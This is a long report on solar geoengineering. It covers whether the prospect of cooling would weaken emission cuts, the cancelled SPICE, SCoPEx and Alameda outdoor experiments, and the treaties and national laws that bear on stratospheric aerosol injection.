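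Leaders may also overestimate how much geoengineering would discourage the public from cutting emissions. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups of players try to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player was a policymaker who could use geoengineering, and the others were citizens who could contribute to mitigation. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected citizens to stop, so they did not use it, even though using it would have left everyone better off.

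The fear of moral hazard was therefore harmful in a game where geoengineering was known to help. Real leaders don't know whether SAI would help. They also set climate policy themselves, and the finding that citizens kept contributing is no evidence that a government would keep its own targets.

### Why a careful planner might cut less

In *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, Clark (2025) argues that common arguments for solar geoengineering imply that it is a substitute for cutting emissions, although official reports routinely insist that it is not. A slow energy transition costs less than a fast one, because power stations can run to the end of their working lives and workers have more time to retrain. If governments should generally prefer cheaper policies, and cooling can safely prevent the damage from extra emissions, then a government with safe cooling should cut emissions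 more slowly. Clark points out that widely used economic models of climate policy have long produced the same result.

If damage rises with the square of warming, a common assumption, a little extra warming does one and a half times as much harm at 3°C as at 2°C. Cooling the planet from 3°C to 2°C would therefore mean that each further emission cut prevents a third less damage from warming. If operators increased the cooling to match every rise in greenhouse gases, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide would cause no extra warming while the programme lasted.

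If cooling did prevent some of the harm from warming, a planner could sensibly spend less on emission cuts. Doing so becomes an error when the planner ignores the remaining harms and risks, such as ocean acidification, the side effects of more aerosol, and the risk that the cooling stops suddenly.

Even a planner who counted those costs might treat later generations unfairly. Clark compares cooling to opioids, which can help someone with a back injury get through physiotherapy. If the patient uses them to keep lifting heavy loads, the injury gets worse and the dose has to rise. Similarly, people alive now could save money on the energy transition and leave their successors dependent on cooling. Clark does not rule out ever using solar geoengineering, but opposes using it to slow the transition.

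### The "geoengineering put"

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, estimate how this trade-off might affect carbon taxes, company values and welfare. A put option limits an investor's losses by guaranteeing a selling price. Cooling would similarly limit the damage from warming, but each further rise in carbon dioxide would add to the masked warming, which Hartzmark and Shue call "ecological debt".

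The model starts with carbon dioxide at 427 parts per million (ppm). At about 512 ppm, warming reaches 2°C, and a badly affected country starts cooling the planet or pushes others to do so. The programme then holds warming at 2°C however much carbon dioxide accumulates. Each year, there is a 0.5% chance that the programme ends permanently. Besides allowing warming to resume, ending it would cut the world's productivity by about 1% at 600 ppm, 5% at 700 ppm and 12.5% at 800 ppm.

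A global planner sets a carbon tax equal to the harm done by emitting another tonne. At 600 ppm, that tax would be $121 a tonne without cooling, but only $33 with cooling that could never fail. The lower tax encourages people to burn more fossil fuel, so carbon accumulates faster when cooling caps the temperature. The risk that cooling will end raises the tax as the amount of masked warming grows. Above about 665 ppm, the tax is higher than it would be without cooling.

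The main effects, compared with a world where cooling is impossible, are:

| | Today (427 ppm) | When cooling begins (512 ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| Best carbon tax | 3.4% lower | 45% lower |
| Value of fossil fuel companies | 6.5% higher | 59% higher |
| Welfare, measured as consumption | 0.015% higher | 0.19% higher |

Hartzmark and Shue suggest that the expectation of cooling may help explain why actual carbon taxes are so low. In their main scenario, however, it lowers a $70 tax by only about $2.40, which is too little to explain much. The effect is much larger if people expect cooling sooner. A programme that held warming at 1.5°C would reduce today's optimal tax by about 29%.

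Ending the programme safely is difficult even with new technology. The model limits carbon removal to 1.92 ppm a year, even after a breakthrough. Going from 650 ppm back to 512 ppm would therefore take at least 72 years, even with no emissions. At a 0.5% annual risk, the programme has about a 70% chance of lasting that long. Hartzmark and Shue put the chance of a safe ending from 650 ppm at 64% if cheap carbon removal and cheap fusion power are both already available, and 47% if neither is.

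Carbon removal alone could stall at about 644 ppm. As it succeeded, the carbon tax would fall and people would burn more fossil fuel, until new emissions cancelled the removal.

Welfare is higher with cooling in most versions of the model. It can be lower if programmes last only 25 years on average and stopping does more damage at moderate carbon levels. But the model treats the world as a single household, so its results would not show the harm to a country that lost its monsoon. It also leaves out harm from the aerosol while the programme is running. Future welfare is discounted by 2% a year, so a loss a century from now has less than a seventh of the weight of the same loss today. Clark's concern for later generations therefore has little effect on the result.

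The main version also assumes that governments tax carbon at the best rate, which they do not. When Hartzmark and Shue halve the tax, the welfare gain from cooling more than doubles, to 0.038%. Cooling is worth more when governments neglect emission cuts, but if the prospect of cooling caused that neglect, the calculation would overstate the gain by including relief from warming that the prospect had helped to cause.

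### Cutting more to restrain the free driver

Some countries might cut emissions more if they expect cooling, so that the free driver would want less of it. McEvoy and colleagues call this the "anti-driver" incentive. In their model, countries first choose their emission cuts, and the free driver then decides how much to cool.

Let *a* and *b* again be the costs to a country of each unit of too little and too much cooling. If a country wants a share *s* of the free driver's preferred cooling, its total gain or loss from the programme is proportional to

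*as* − *b*(1 − *s*)

If *s* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*), the country loses from the programme and cuts emissions more than it would if cooling were impossible. If *s* is above that level, the country gains and cuts less. The free driver always cuts less.

With Weitzman's three-to-one weighting, total emission cuts rise if the countries' average preference is below 75% of the free driver's, and fall if it is above.

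In one of McEvoy and colleagues' examples, five countries want on average 62.5% as much cooling as the free driver. If too much cooling is as bad as too little, the prospect of cooling reduces total emission cuts when this average is above 50%, and in this example it reduces them by 10%. If too much cooling were three times as bad as too little and nothing else changed, the same equations would give a 20% increase. Whether the prospect of cooling increases or reduces emission cuts therefore depends on how much cooling each government wants, which nobody knows.

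In a more extreme example, four countries want little cooling and a fifth, the free driver, wants six times as much. Each unit of excess cooling does 5.5 times as much harm as a wanted unit does good. The threat of excess cooling doubles total emission cuts. If three of the threatened countries also form an agreement, cuts reach 96% of the level that would be best in a world without cooling. In that world, a three-country agreement would reach 44%. The five countries together are still slightly worse off, because they spend heavily on emission cuts to limit a threat that would not otherwise exist.

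Laboratory results fit this theory fairly well. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, found that players generally cooperated more on emission cuts when solar geoengineering was possible. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to cut less, while those it could harm cut more. But cuts fell significantly as the technology became more effective and its effects more certain.

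If the threat of cooling encourages emission cuts mainly because it frightens people, research that made SAI safer and more predictable could weaken that effect. The same research would also make SAI less harmful if somebody used it, so the weaker incentive to cut emissions is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of research.

The anti-driver incentive may be much weaker outside the laboratory. The model's examples have only five countries, whereas most real countries emit too little to change how much cooling a free driver wants. They would also have to pay for cuts now to influence a deployment that might be decades away.

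### Have governments or companies used the excuse?

Surveys of individuals are weak evidence about lobbying. An oil company that wants a weaker rule may need to persuade only a few ministers or legislators, and a small shift in public opinion might not stop the company. The experiments also measured reactions to a short text about a technology that nobody was using. People might react differently after ten years of successful cooling.

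Wagner expects vested interests to exploit the prospect of cooling, even though his Facebook experiment found little effect on the public. Both can be true because lobbyists have much more to gain than ordinary Facebook users. If Hartzmark and Shue are right, the expectation of future cooling already makes fossil fuel companies more valuable, which gives them a reason to encourage that expectation.

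SRM360 found no sign of fossil fuel money in the field, however, and a motive alone is not evidence that anyone has acted on it. The clearest example of the argument in Clark's paper comes from Alan Carlin, an economist who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency for over 30 years. In 2007 Carlin wrote that managing sunlight would "allow continued growth of fossil fuel use" at much lower cost than cutting emissions. His recommendation does not show that any government weakened its policy.

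President Johnson's advisers came closer in 1965, but there was no programme of emission cuts for their suggestion of reflective particles to weaken.

*Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that Britain's climate policy after 2009 counts against the fear of moral hazard. British leaders had received an extensive briefing on solar geoengineering that year. The example is useful, but nobody knows what Britain would have done without the briefing. The technology was also far from ready, so ministers could hardly have relied on it.

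The best evidence that the prospect of cooling weakens emission cuts would be a case where a government included future cooling in its calculations when it relaxed a climate target. Researchers could look for such cases in the models and carbon budgets that ministries use to set targets. Finding none would be less informative, because a government can delay cuts without giving its real reason.

Financial markets could provide an earlier test. If a large state unexpectedly funded a fleet of aircraft, a rise in fossil fuel shares and a fall in the price of future emission permits would show that investors expected weaker climate policy. To find out whether the investors were right, researchers would have to compare emission targets over several years between states that gained access to SAI and similar states that did not.

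Even if a government clearly scaled back its emission cuts, it might be making a reasonable trade or using the prospect of cooling as an excuse. Its spending on carbon removal and backup aircraft would help to distinguish the two. A government that had seriously weighed the risk of cooling stopping suddenly would be paying for both, while one that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to pay for either.

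## Outdoor experiments that were cancelled

The fear that research will lead to deployment has had its clearest practical effect on small outdoor experiments. Between 2012 and 2024, three university teams in Britain and the United States gave up tests that would have released water, a little powdered limestone or sea salt. None of the tests could have changed the climate, and the dispute was mostly about what they might lead to.

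### SPICE: a hose, a balloon and a patent

Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) began in 2010, funded mostly by British research councils. Researchers from four universities studied alternatives to sulfate, modelled the effects of releasing particles and designed a way to lift them. According to the University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival*, a helium balloon would hold up a 1 km hose while engineers pumped water through it and observed how the balloon and hose behaved in different weather. They would have sprayed about two bathtubs of water in total.

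Although the water was harmless, the hose was a prototype for deployment. Chestney reported for Reuters that the team intended to scale up gradually to a possible balloon at 20 km, carrying sulfates or other particles, so it was accurate to call the test a first step in the engineers' plan.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of the funders, had an advisory panel review the test before it could go ahead. The panel imposed a six-month delay and told the team to talk to concerned groups first. Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, who led SPICE, warned that any postponement would effectively cancel the test, because the results would be less valuable the later they came. In public workshops on SPICE, nearly all participants would have let the test proceed, but very few were comfortable with using stratospheric aerosols.

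The team then discovered a patent application for equipment to spread particles in the stratosphere from a balloon or airship. Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop that led to SPICE, had filed it with Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer in charge of the hose test. They had filed it before the team proposed SPICE, but SRM360's *SPICE* entry says the other researchers learned of it only about a year into the project. Watson called it "a potentially significant conflict of interest" in Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012), because British funders require anyone who applies for or assesses a grant to declare such interests.

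In May 2012 the partners agreed to call off the outdoor test. Watson blamed both the patent and the lack of international rules for this kind of research. It is hard to tell which reason was decisive, since the delay had already made the test less useful. But the patent should have been properly disclosed, even if nobody had objected to geoengineering.

### SCoPEx and the flight over Kiruna

In 2014, researchers at Harvard proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), later led by David Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch. A balloon would have released between 100 g and 2 kg of calcium carbonate, the main mineral in limestone, at an altitude of about 20 km. Propellers would have mixed the powder into a column of air roughly 1 km long and 100 m wide, then carried the instruments back through it to measure how the particles and the surrounding gases changed. The Keutsch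 Group hoped to follow the column for more than 24 hours.

Calcium carbonate might cause much less stratospheric heating and ozone damage than sulfate. But it does not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knows how it would react there. The team said it wanted to improve climate models, which might be making solar geoengineering "look too good", and that it was not building deployment hardware. It chose a balloon partly because a real programme would probably use aircraft. Keith, Keutsch and eight colleagues also promised not to file patents on the work, so the project avoided the two features that had made SPICE most suspect, deployment hardware and patents.

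Harvard created an independent advisory committee in 2019 to judge the experiment's scientific merit, its risks and how the team should consult the public. Talati, who served on it and later co-chaired it, thinks Harvard acted too late. The researchers had designed the experiment years earlier, and the university had set up the committee expecting a flight in the United States.

American balloon operators could not offer a suitable launch in early summer 2021, so the team planned its first flight with the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which launches balloons near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The flight was meant to test the steering, power and communications of a platform that had never flown, without releasing any material.

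The flight needed two approvals. The advisory committee had to recommend it to Harvard. The Swedish Space Corporation would then make the final decision on legal and ethical grounds, according to its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021). The Saami, the Indigenous people on whose lands Kiruna stands, had no part in either step. The Saami Council, which represents them, first heard of the flight in February 2021 from two campaign groups, ETC Group and the Indigenous Environmental Network, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023).

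Later that month, the Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote a letter demanding that the flight be cancelled. They objected to the lack of consultation, but most of the letter concerned SAI itself, including termination shock and the risk that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They wrote that there were "no acceptable reasons" for conducting SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else.

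Keith replied that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and had offered the Council a meeting once it raised concerns. The Council declined. Its vice president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, said a meeting would look like a negotiation, as if a few adjustments could make the test acceptable (Kahn and Levien, 2021, *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*). She accepted that the flight itself carried limited risk, but objected to it as "a piece of the puzzle" in developing the technology.

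On 31 March the advisory committee recommended that Harvard suspend the flight until someone had consulted people in Sweden. *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it the same day, noting that scientists were divided over geoengineering. The Council wanted a permanent stop rather than a delay, so a consultation would have satisfied it only if it ended in a refusal.

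The project continued for three more years without a flight. The team considered an American launch, and the Council, supported by more than 30 Indigenous organisations, wrote to ask Harvard to abandon SCoPEx altogether. Keith moved to the University of Chicago in 2023, and in August of that year the team told the committee that it had suspended work. On 18 March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. Shaw and Stock, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, said that the platform would be used for unrelated research and that Harvard would continue to study solar geoengineering.

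Neither Harvard nor the committee had forbidden the experiment. Keith told Frumkin and Peng that critical news coverage and activist pressure had made it hard to continue (*Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*). ETC Group (2024) called the cancellation a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples.

### Sea salt in Alameda

Two weeks later, a University of Washington team sprayed a fine mist of salt water from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. The team used a machine resembling a snow cannon, and sensors up to 200 m from the nozzles measured how the salt particles spread. The researchers were testing whether the sprayer could make particles of the right size for marine cloud brightening, and they did not try to brighten any clouds.

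The researchers had hired consultants to check the legal requirements beforehand. Farallon Strategies' *Assessment of Approval Processes for Small-Scale Atmospheric Sea Salt Process Studies* (2024) found that the study would emit less than 100 tons a year, too little to require a federal air permit. It also concluded that the study needed no further approval from the city because the museum's existing permits covered it. The evidence for this was a letter from the museum, and nobody appears to have asked the city, which owned the pier.

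City officials learned of the experiment from the news. A New York Times report of 2 April, reprinted by CICOES, a research institute at the university, said the organisers had kept the details "tightly held" because they feared critics would try to stop them. The City of Alameda's *City responds to questions* (2024) says the city ordered a halt because the spraying violated the museum's lease. By then the team had sprayed on six days, for less than three minutes at a time.

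The city then commissioned its own experts, who found "little to no risk" to residents or wildlife. City staff drafted conditions for resuming the work, such as air monitors and limited hours. The council still rejected the experiment unanimously on 4 June. City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists concerns including the lack of notice, the failure to contact regional regulators, and the wish for more analysis of the health effects of working so close to the public. Council member Malia Vella said at the meeting that approving the work afterwards would reward the failure to disclose it, according to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*.

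In July 2025 Politico reported on internal documents describing a possible later test over 3,900 square miles of ocean, about 0.002% of the Earth's surface. Slashdot's *Researchers Quietly Planned a Test to Dim Sunlight Over 3,900 Square Miles* quotes a passage in which Daniele Visioni of Cornell said that even a test that size would be unlikely to alter weather patterns. Sarah Doherty, who directs the Washington programme, denied that the team was working towards such a test. In SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025), she said the documents described hypothetical studies already in the published literature. But she admitted that the team had been too cautious and had waited too long to tell the public.

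### Britain tries again

ARIA's £56.8 million programme is the largest public attempt to do outdoor research since these failures. It announced 22 projects, five of which include small outdoor experiments, according to Talati. ARIA built independent oversight into a programme of many experiments, whereas Harvard's committee had to invent rules for a single project already under way. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann have compared ARIA's programme to treating cancer with aspirin.

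ARIA's November 2026 account of the programme described its governance studies at length but gave no results from the outdoor tests. The agency's rules will only be properly tested when a community refuses a project that ARIA wants to fund, or when an early result gives ARIA a reason to stop.

### Is a small experiment a first step?

The dispute over SCoPEx was mainly about whether a small experiment should be judged by the technology it might help develop, and little of it concerned the balloon itself. A draft public engagement plan said that no research project should have to answer questions about moral hazard or about who would control deployment. The Saami Council replied that the risks of SAI were so unusual that SCoPEx "cannot be treated like other research".

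Defenders think this holds geoengineering researchers to an unfair standard. Keith points out that environmental scientists often release materials outdoors. Talati cites an experiment that put thousands of litres of lime-enriched seawater into a Florida estuary to study carbon removal. SCoPEx would have released at most 2 kg, roughly a six-billionth of the mass of sulfur dioxide needed each year for 1°C of cooling. The refusals make little sense on grounds of physical risk. But that argument cannot persuade opponents who already accept that the risk is small, as Larsson-Blind did.

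Opponents fear that experiments will build momentum toward deployment. Hiar (2024) reports in *Geoengineering faces a local vote with global consequences* that a representative of the Hands Off Mother Earth Alliance, an anti-geoengineering coalition, told Alameda's council that the test would create a "slippery slope" to deployment and make the technology seem legitimate. There is some evidence that researchers planned to go beyond the initial tests. SPICE's engineers hoped to build a larger balloon, and Farallon Strategies described the Alameda work as the first phase of a study in which each phase would build on the last. Indigenous groups also have a practical reason to refuse early. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?*, they have often found that an early refusal is their only chance to stop a project, because developers later treat the money already spent as a reason to continue.

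Even a larger experiment would be far from a cooling programme. A government would still have to pay for a fleet of aircraft and face other states' objections, and a kilogram-scale test would not remove those obstacles. An experiment can also weaken the case for deployment. SCoPEx could have made calcium carbonate less attractive by finding that it destroyed ozone after all, or more attractive with a good result, and nobody could know the outcome beforehand.

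AI Impacts concluded in 2023 that preventing research can prevent deployment, because large countries seem unwilling to use a technology that nobody has tested outdoors. That would mean the campaigners' strategy works. But governments had other reasons to hold back, including cost, diplomatic risk and lack of interest, so their inaction is weak evidence that the lack of experiments stopped them.

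The cancelled tests cannot show whether success would have led to something bigger. An Australian trial of cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef is more informative because it went ahead. The researchers obtained consent from the local Indigenous organisation, which sent an observer. No programme to cool the planet has followed, but only a few years have passed. The trial shows that early consultation can succeed, at least when the people consulted have their own reef to protect.

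### Did the cancellations help less open actors?

Defenders of outdoor research predict that if universities cannot experiment openly, others will experiment with less scrutiny. Very little such experimentation followed the cancellation of SPICE. Harvard researchers proposed a new experiment two years later, and small private balloon launches did not begin for about a decade.

Events after the Kiruna decision fit the prediction better. *Do small outdoor geoengineering experiments require governance?* (Jinnah, Talati et al., 2024) describes SCoPEx as what would have been the world's first outdoor SAI experiment. By the time Harvard cancelled it, project SATAN and Make Sunsets had both sent sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere without oversight by an independent committee. Stardust raised most of its money after the Alameda vote.

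The timing does not prove that the cancellation of SCoPEx led to the founding of Stardust. Stardust's founders started the company before SCoPEx was officially cancelled, and Harvard's planned release of 2 kg of material would not have done the engineering work they had in mind. Public research also continued. Keith took his research to Chicago, Harvard kept its programme, and Britain committed far more to ARIA's projects than it had spent on SPICE. Funding for the field as a whole kept growing despite the cancelled experiments.

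There is better evidence that opposition encourages secrecy. The Alameda organisers, who worked at a public university, hid their plans because they expected critics to intervene. They had seen Harvard announce its experiment, appoint a committee and never carry out the flight. Their secrecy led to the cancellation, since the city's experts had found almost nothing wrong with the spray itself. A company testing over a private airfield would not have needed the council's permission.

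This gives campaigners a reason to distinguish researchers who disclose their plans from those who don't, but most reject that distinction. After the Kiruna test flight was cancelled, Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* argued that consultation could not resolve the technology's fundamental risks. Organisers gain little from being open if every outdoor experiment meets the same opposition.

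The defenders' claim that refusals push research into private hands would be much stronger if scientists whose public experiments were cancelled later took company money for similar work. Checking this would require tracking those scientists, which is hard because Stardust has not fully disclosed its university ties.

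## What the law forbids and permits

Alameda could stop a salt-water sprayer because the city owned the pier and the spraying broke the museum's lease. No international body has comparable control over the stratosphere. Suppose a state flies sulfur dioxide from its own airbases and releases it in its own airspace, hoping to protect its people from extreme heat, while its neighbours object. Several treaties cover part of this, but none was designed for SAI. In their review *Solar Geoengineering*, Parson and Keith (2024) conclude that no existing treaty body has a mandate that would include controlling SRM, or the capacity to do so effectively.

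| Instrument | What it covers | Whom it binds | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), 1976 | Hostile use of environmental modification | Nearly 80 states, including nine of Horton and colleagues' ten capable states (France never joined) | Yes |
| Convention on Biological Diversity, 2010 decision | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Nobody; it is advice to the parties | The convention is, but the decision is not binding |
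| London Protocol, 2013 amendment | Putting material into the sea for marine geoengineering | Only states that ratify it | No |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | Damage to the ozone layer | Every UN member | Yes |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Pollution of the sea from any source | About 170 parties, not including the United States | Yes |
| Paris Agreement | Emissions, carbon removal, adaptation and finance | Nearly every state; the United States left in January 2026 | Yes |

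### What the treaties would mean for this state

ENMOD is the closest thing to a prohibition. Parson and Keith think its definition of environmental modification clearly includes SRM. But the treaty forbids only military or other hostile use as a means of injuring another party. The state in this example wants to cool itself, and though its neighbours may suffer, it gains nothing from their suffering. ENMOD's parties also promised to cooperate in the "peaceful utilization of the environment", and Parson and Keith say this promise could even support international research on SRM.

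The answer would change if the state chose its injection sites to dry out a rival's farmland. A party that suspected this could complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could each veto any action.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2010 decision, which opponents of geoengineering often call a moratorium, invites governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" and they have properly considered the risks. It exempts small scientific studies in a controlled setting. The full wording is on the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* page. Jinnah and Dove point out that the parties are only "invited" to do this, whereas a binding rule would say they "shall". The convention has 196 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's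 *2024 United Nations Biodiversity Conference* (2024), but the United States is not one of them.

The parties reaffirmed the decision in 2012 and again in 2024, according to *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, Hassan's (2024) report from the meeting in Cali. They have done much less to carry it out. When the convention's secretariat asked governments in 2013 and 2015 what measures they had taken, only Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia replied. In a 2016 decision, reproduced by the treaty database InforMEA, the parties noted that "very few Parties responded".

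ETC Group (2024) argues that countries which sponsor or allow experiments could be violating these decisions. The decisions are invitations, so a state cannot violate them in the strict legal sense. Still, almost every government has endorsed the same warning several times, and a court could treat that as evidence of how a careful state should behave. The convention's own articles are binding. Article 3 makes states responsible for preventing damage to other countries' environments, and Article 14 covers impact assessment and consultation, though with broad qualifications such as "as far as possible".

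The London Protocol regulates dumping at sea. In 2013, the year after Russ George's iron release in the Pacific, its parties adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. The International Maritime Organization, which hosts the treaty, describes the amendment on its *Marine geoengineering* page as a ban on all such activities except legitimate research. Parson and Keith read it more narrowly, because the only activity it names is ocean fertilisation.

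The amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the protocol's 55 parties, or 37 states. By January 2025, six had ratified it, according to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025). The parties drew up a work plan later that year to increase ratifications, the IMO reports. Even if the amendment takes effect, it would not apply to a state releasing gas in the stratosphere. It could cover marine cloud brightening, which the parties have considered adding.

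The ozone treaties look more promising for the neighbours. Under the Vienna Convention, states must take appropriate measures against human activities likely to harm people or the environment by changing the ozone layer. The neighbours could cite the World Meteorological Organization's estimate that SAI could delay the recovery of the ozone hole by decades. But the convention leaves the detailed limits to the Montreal Protocol, whose list of controlled chemicals does not include sulfur dioxide. Governments could amend the protocol to cover stratospheric sulfur, as they did in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. An amendment would bind only the states that ratified it, though, and the deploying state could refuse.

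Some of the sulfur would fall into the sea, where states have a duty to prevent pollution. The neighbours would have to show that this sulfur did harm, which would be difficult because carbon dioxide acidifies the oceans far more. The law of the sea also forbids states to turn one type of pollution into another. In its 2024 opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that marine geoengineering could break this rule. The neighbours could argue that SAI also breaks it, by replacing some of the harm from greenhouse gases with harm from sulfur, but no court has tested that argument.

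The Paris Agreement does not mention SRM. Its parties must prepare plans for cutting emissions, and cooling the planet with aerosol would not count towards those plans. A state that injected sulfur would not be in breach if it kept cutting emissions, but it might be if it neglected its plan because it had SAI.

### Duties that bind every state

States also have duties under customary international law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they consider them obligatory. These duties apply to a state whether or not it has joined a particular treaty.

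In the oldest relevant case, sulfur dioxide fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible, ruling that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. They required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

Modern international law requires states to exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm abroad. A state must do what could reasonably be expected of it, but it does not guarantee that no harm will occur. If an activity risks significant harm across a border, the state must assess the impact beforehand. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the countries that might be harmed.

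The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025 make these duties more demanding. The International Court of Justice held that the duties cover the whole climate system, that the standard of care is stringent, and that states owe the duties to everyone. A country could therefore object to the deployment without first proving that it had suffered harm itself, such as a failed harvest.

The non-use campaign relies on these opinions, but they are only advisory, and the deploying state could also cite them to argue that it was meeting a duty to protect people from dangerous warming. The customary principles give little guidance for weighing that argument because, as Parson and Keith observe, none of them accounts for a technology that reduces some climate risks while introducing new ones.

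### Why a claim for damages would be hard to win

A neighbour that wanted compensation would have to prove that the deploying state had broken a duty and that the breach had caused the loss. Petchetti and Visioni's classifiers took 8–14 years to detect the pattern of a whole programme, which is much easier than attributing one failed harvest to it.

Suppose a district had a 5% chance of severe drought each year before the injections and has an 8% chance afterwards. The programme is then responsible for three out of every eight droughts, but nobody can tell which three. Any particular drought would probably have happened anyway. The injections would have to more than double the risk before the programme was more likely than not to have caused a given drought.

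A court could deal with this by awarding three-eighths of each loss. But the deploying state might also reply with a model in which continued warming, without injections, would have raised the chance of drought to 10%. On that comparison, the programme has prevented droughts and the neighbour has lost nothing. The claim would then depend mainly on whether the judges compared the district's current climate with its earlier one or with the hotter one it had avoided.

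In 2025 the International Court of Justice said that a claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. It thought claimants could show this for damage from climate change, though with more difficulty than for local pollution. Scientists have long records of greenhouse gas emissions and warming, but they would have very little comparable evidence from the early years of an SAI programme.

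The neighbours might also have no court to go to. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France over its nuclear tests. France refused to take part, and then withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The court never decided whether the tests were lawful, because France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

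States could also bring a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose parties agree in advance to binding settlement of many disputes. The Philippines brought one against China over the South China Sea and won most of its claims in 2016. China rejected the ruling and has not complied with it.

### Two failed proposals at the UN

The UN Environment Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, has twice considered proposals on solar geoengineering, neither of which would have restricted it. In 2019 Switzerland asked for an assessment of the technologies, their risks, current work on them and options for governing them. Ten countries supported the proposal, including Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Senegal. All four lost plant growth in the Royal Society's simulation of a programme confined to the Northern Hemisphere.

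Switzerland withdrew the text before a vote. Jinnah and Dove attribute the failure to disagreements about existing governance and the precautionary principle, and to the delegates' lack of technical understanding. Press reports at the time named the United States and Saudi Arabia as the main opponents.

Switzerland, Monaco, Guinea, Senegal, Georgia and Israel proposed a nearly identical resolution in 2024. This time the strongest opposition came from the African Group, even though two of the sponsors were African. Djibouti, speaking for the group, said SRM posed "severe and maybe even existential risks to Africa and to the world". The African states, Brazil, Pakistan and Fiji wanted the text to mention a non-use agreement, but the United States opposed this.

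The African Group was open to some UN work on the subject. Jinnah and Dove report that it proposed a scientific consultative group with balanced regional membership. The final version of the resolution, which the African Group submitted, only asked the UN Environment Programme to report on options for a public collection of existing information. It also failed, because delegates could not agree on which institutions should be involved or whether the work should cover benefits as well as risks. No official summary of the negotiations is public, and observers' accounts differ in places.

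Beyond the wording, governments disagreed about what a UN assessment would do. Some thought it would help them control the technology, while others thought it would make the technology respectable. A government that only wanted to keep its options open could let the two sides block each other.

No government proposed a resolution at the 2025 assembly, and most activity has since moved to smaller groups. African states, for example, have discussed a non-use agreement, and the EU supports a moratorium. IUCN's *Developing a policy on geoengineering*, a draft motion for the 2025 congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, urged all governments to adhere to the biodiversity convention's decisions. The union's members include governments and campaign groups, but its motions do not bind them. Martin and Moore's proposed treaty to prevent conflict is not being negotiated.

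### National law

Domestic law carries penalties, and in the United States it has changed quickly. Tennessee passed the first state ban in 2024. It prohibits releasing chemicals or other substances "by any means" with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida followed in 2025. As of October 2025, Poulin had counted more than 44 proposed state bans. Most target deployment, but bills in Maine and Texas would also have banned research.

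Many of these bills respond more to the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory than to SAI. Believers think that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals that someone is secretly spraying to poison people or control the weather. The trails are mostly condensed water vapour. Poulin cites a 2017 study in which at least 10% of Americans considered the theory completely true, and notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has repeated it. The theory's influence shows in the drafting of bills such as Maine's, which covered SAI along with excessive microwave radiation and harmful nuclear emissions.

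Tennessee's law does not cover ordinary aircraft trails, because airlines do not make them with the express purpose of changing the weather. It does apply to scientists, and because it sets no minimum quantity, a release as small as SCoPEx's 2 kg would appear to be illegal.

A state ban would also do little to stop a national programme, because under the US Constitution states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations. The federal reporting law that applies to Make Sunsets exempts people who work solely for the federal government. In July 2025 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene introduced the Clear Skies Act, which would have made weather modification and SRM federal crimes. The bill had not reached a vote when she left Congress the following January.

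European governments have mostly taken positions rather than passed bans. The Council of the EU has called for a moratorium, but this is a diplomatic position and would not by itself make a deployment illegal. British ministers say they are not deploying SRM and have no plans to, while ARIA pays for outdoor tests. Any of these governments could change its policy without breaking a law on SAI. A government can also close its territory to private launches, as Mexico has said it will, but it has no authority over aerosol that drifts in from abroad.

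### What would be a clear breach today

Injecting sulfur to injure another country would clearly violate ENMOD, at least for its parties. Releasing it from aircraft in another country's airspace without permission would violate that country's sovereignty. The need for permission could be a practical obstacle for a state that needed routes or bases in both hemispheres.

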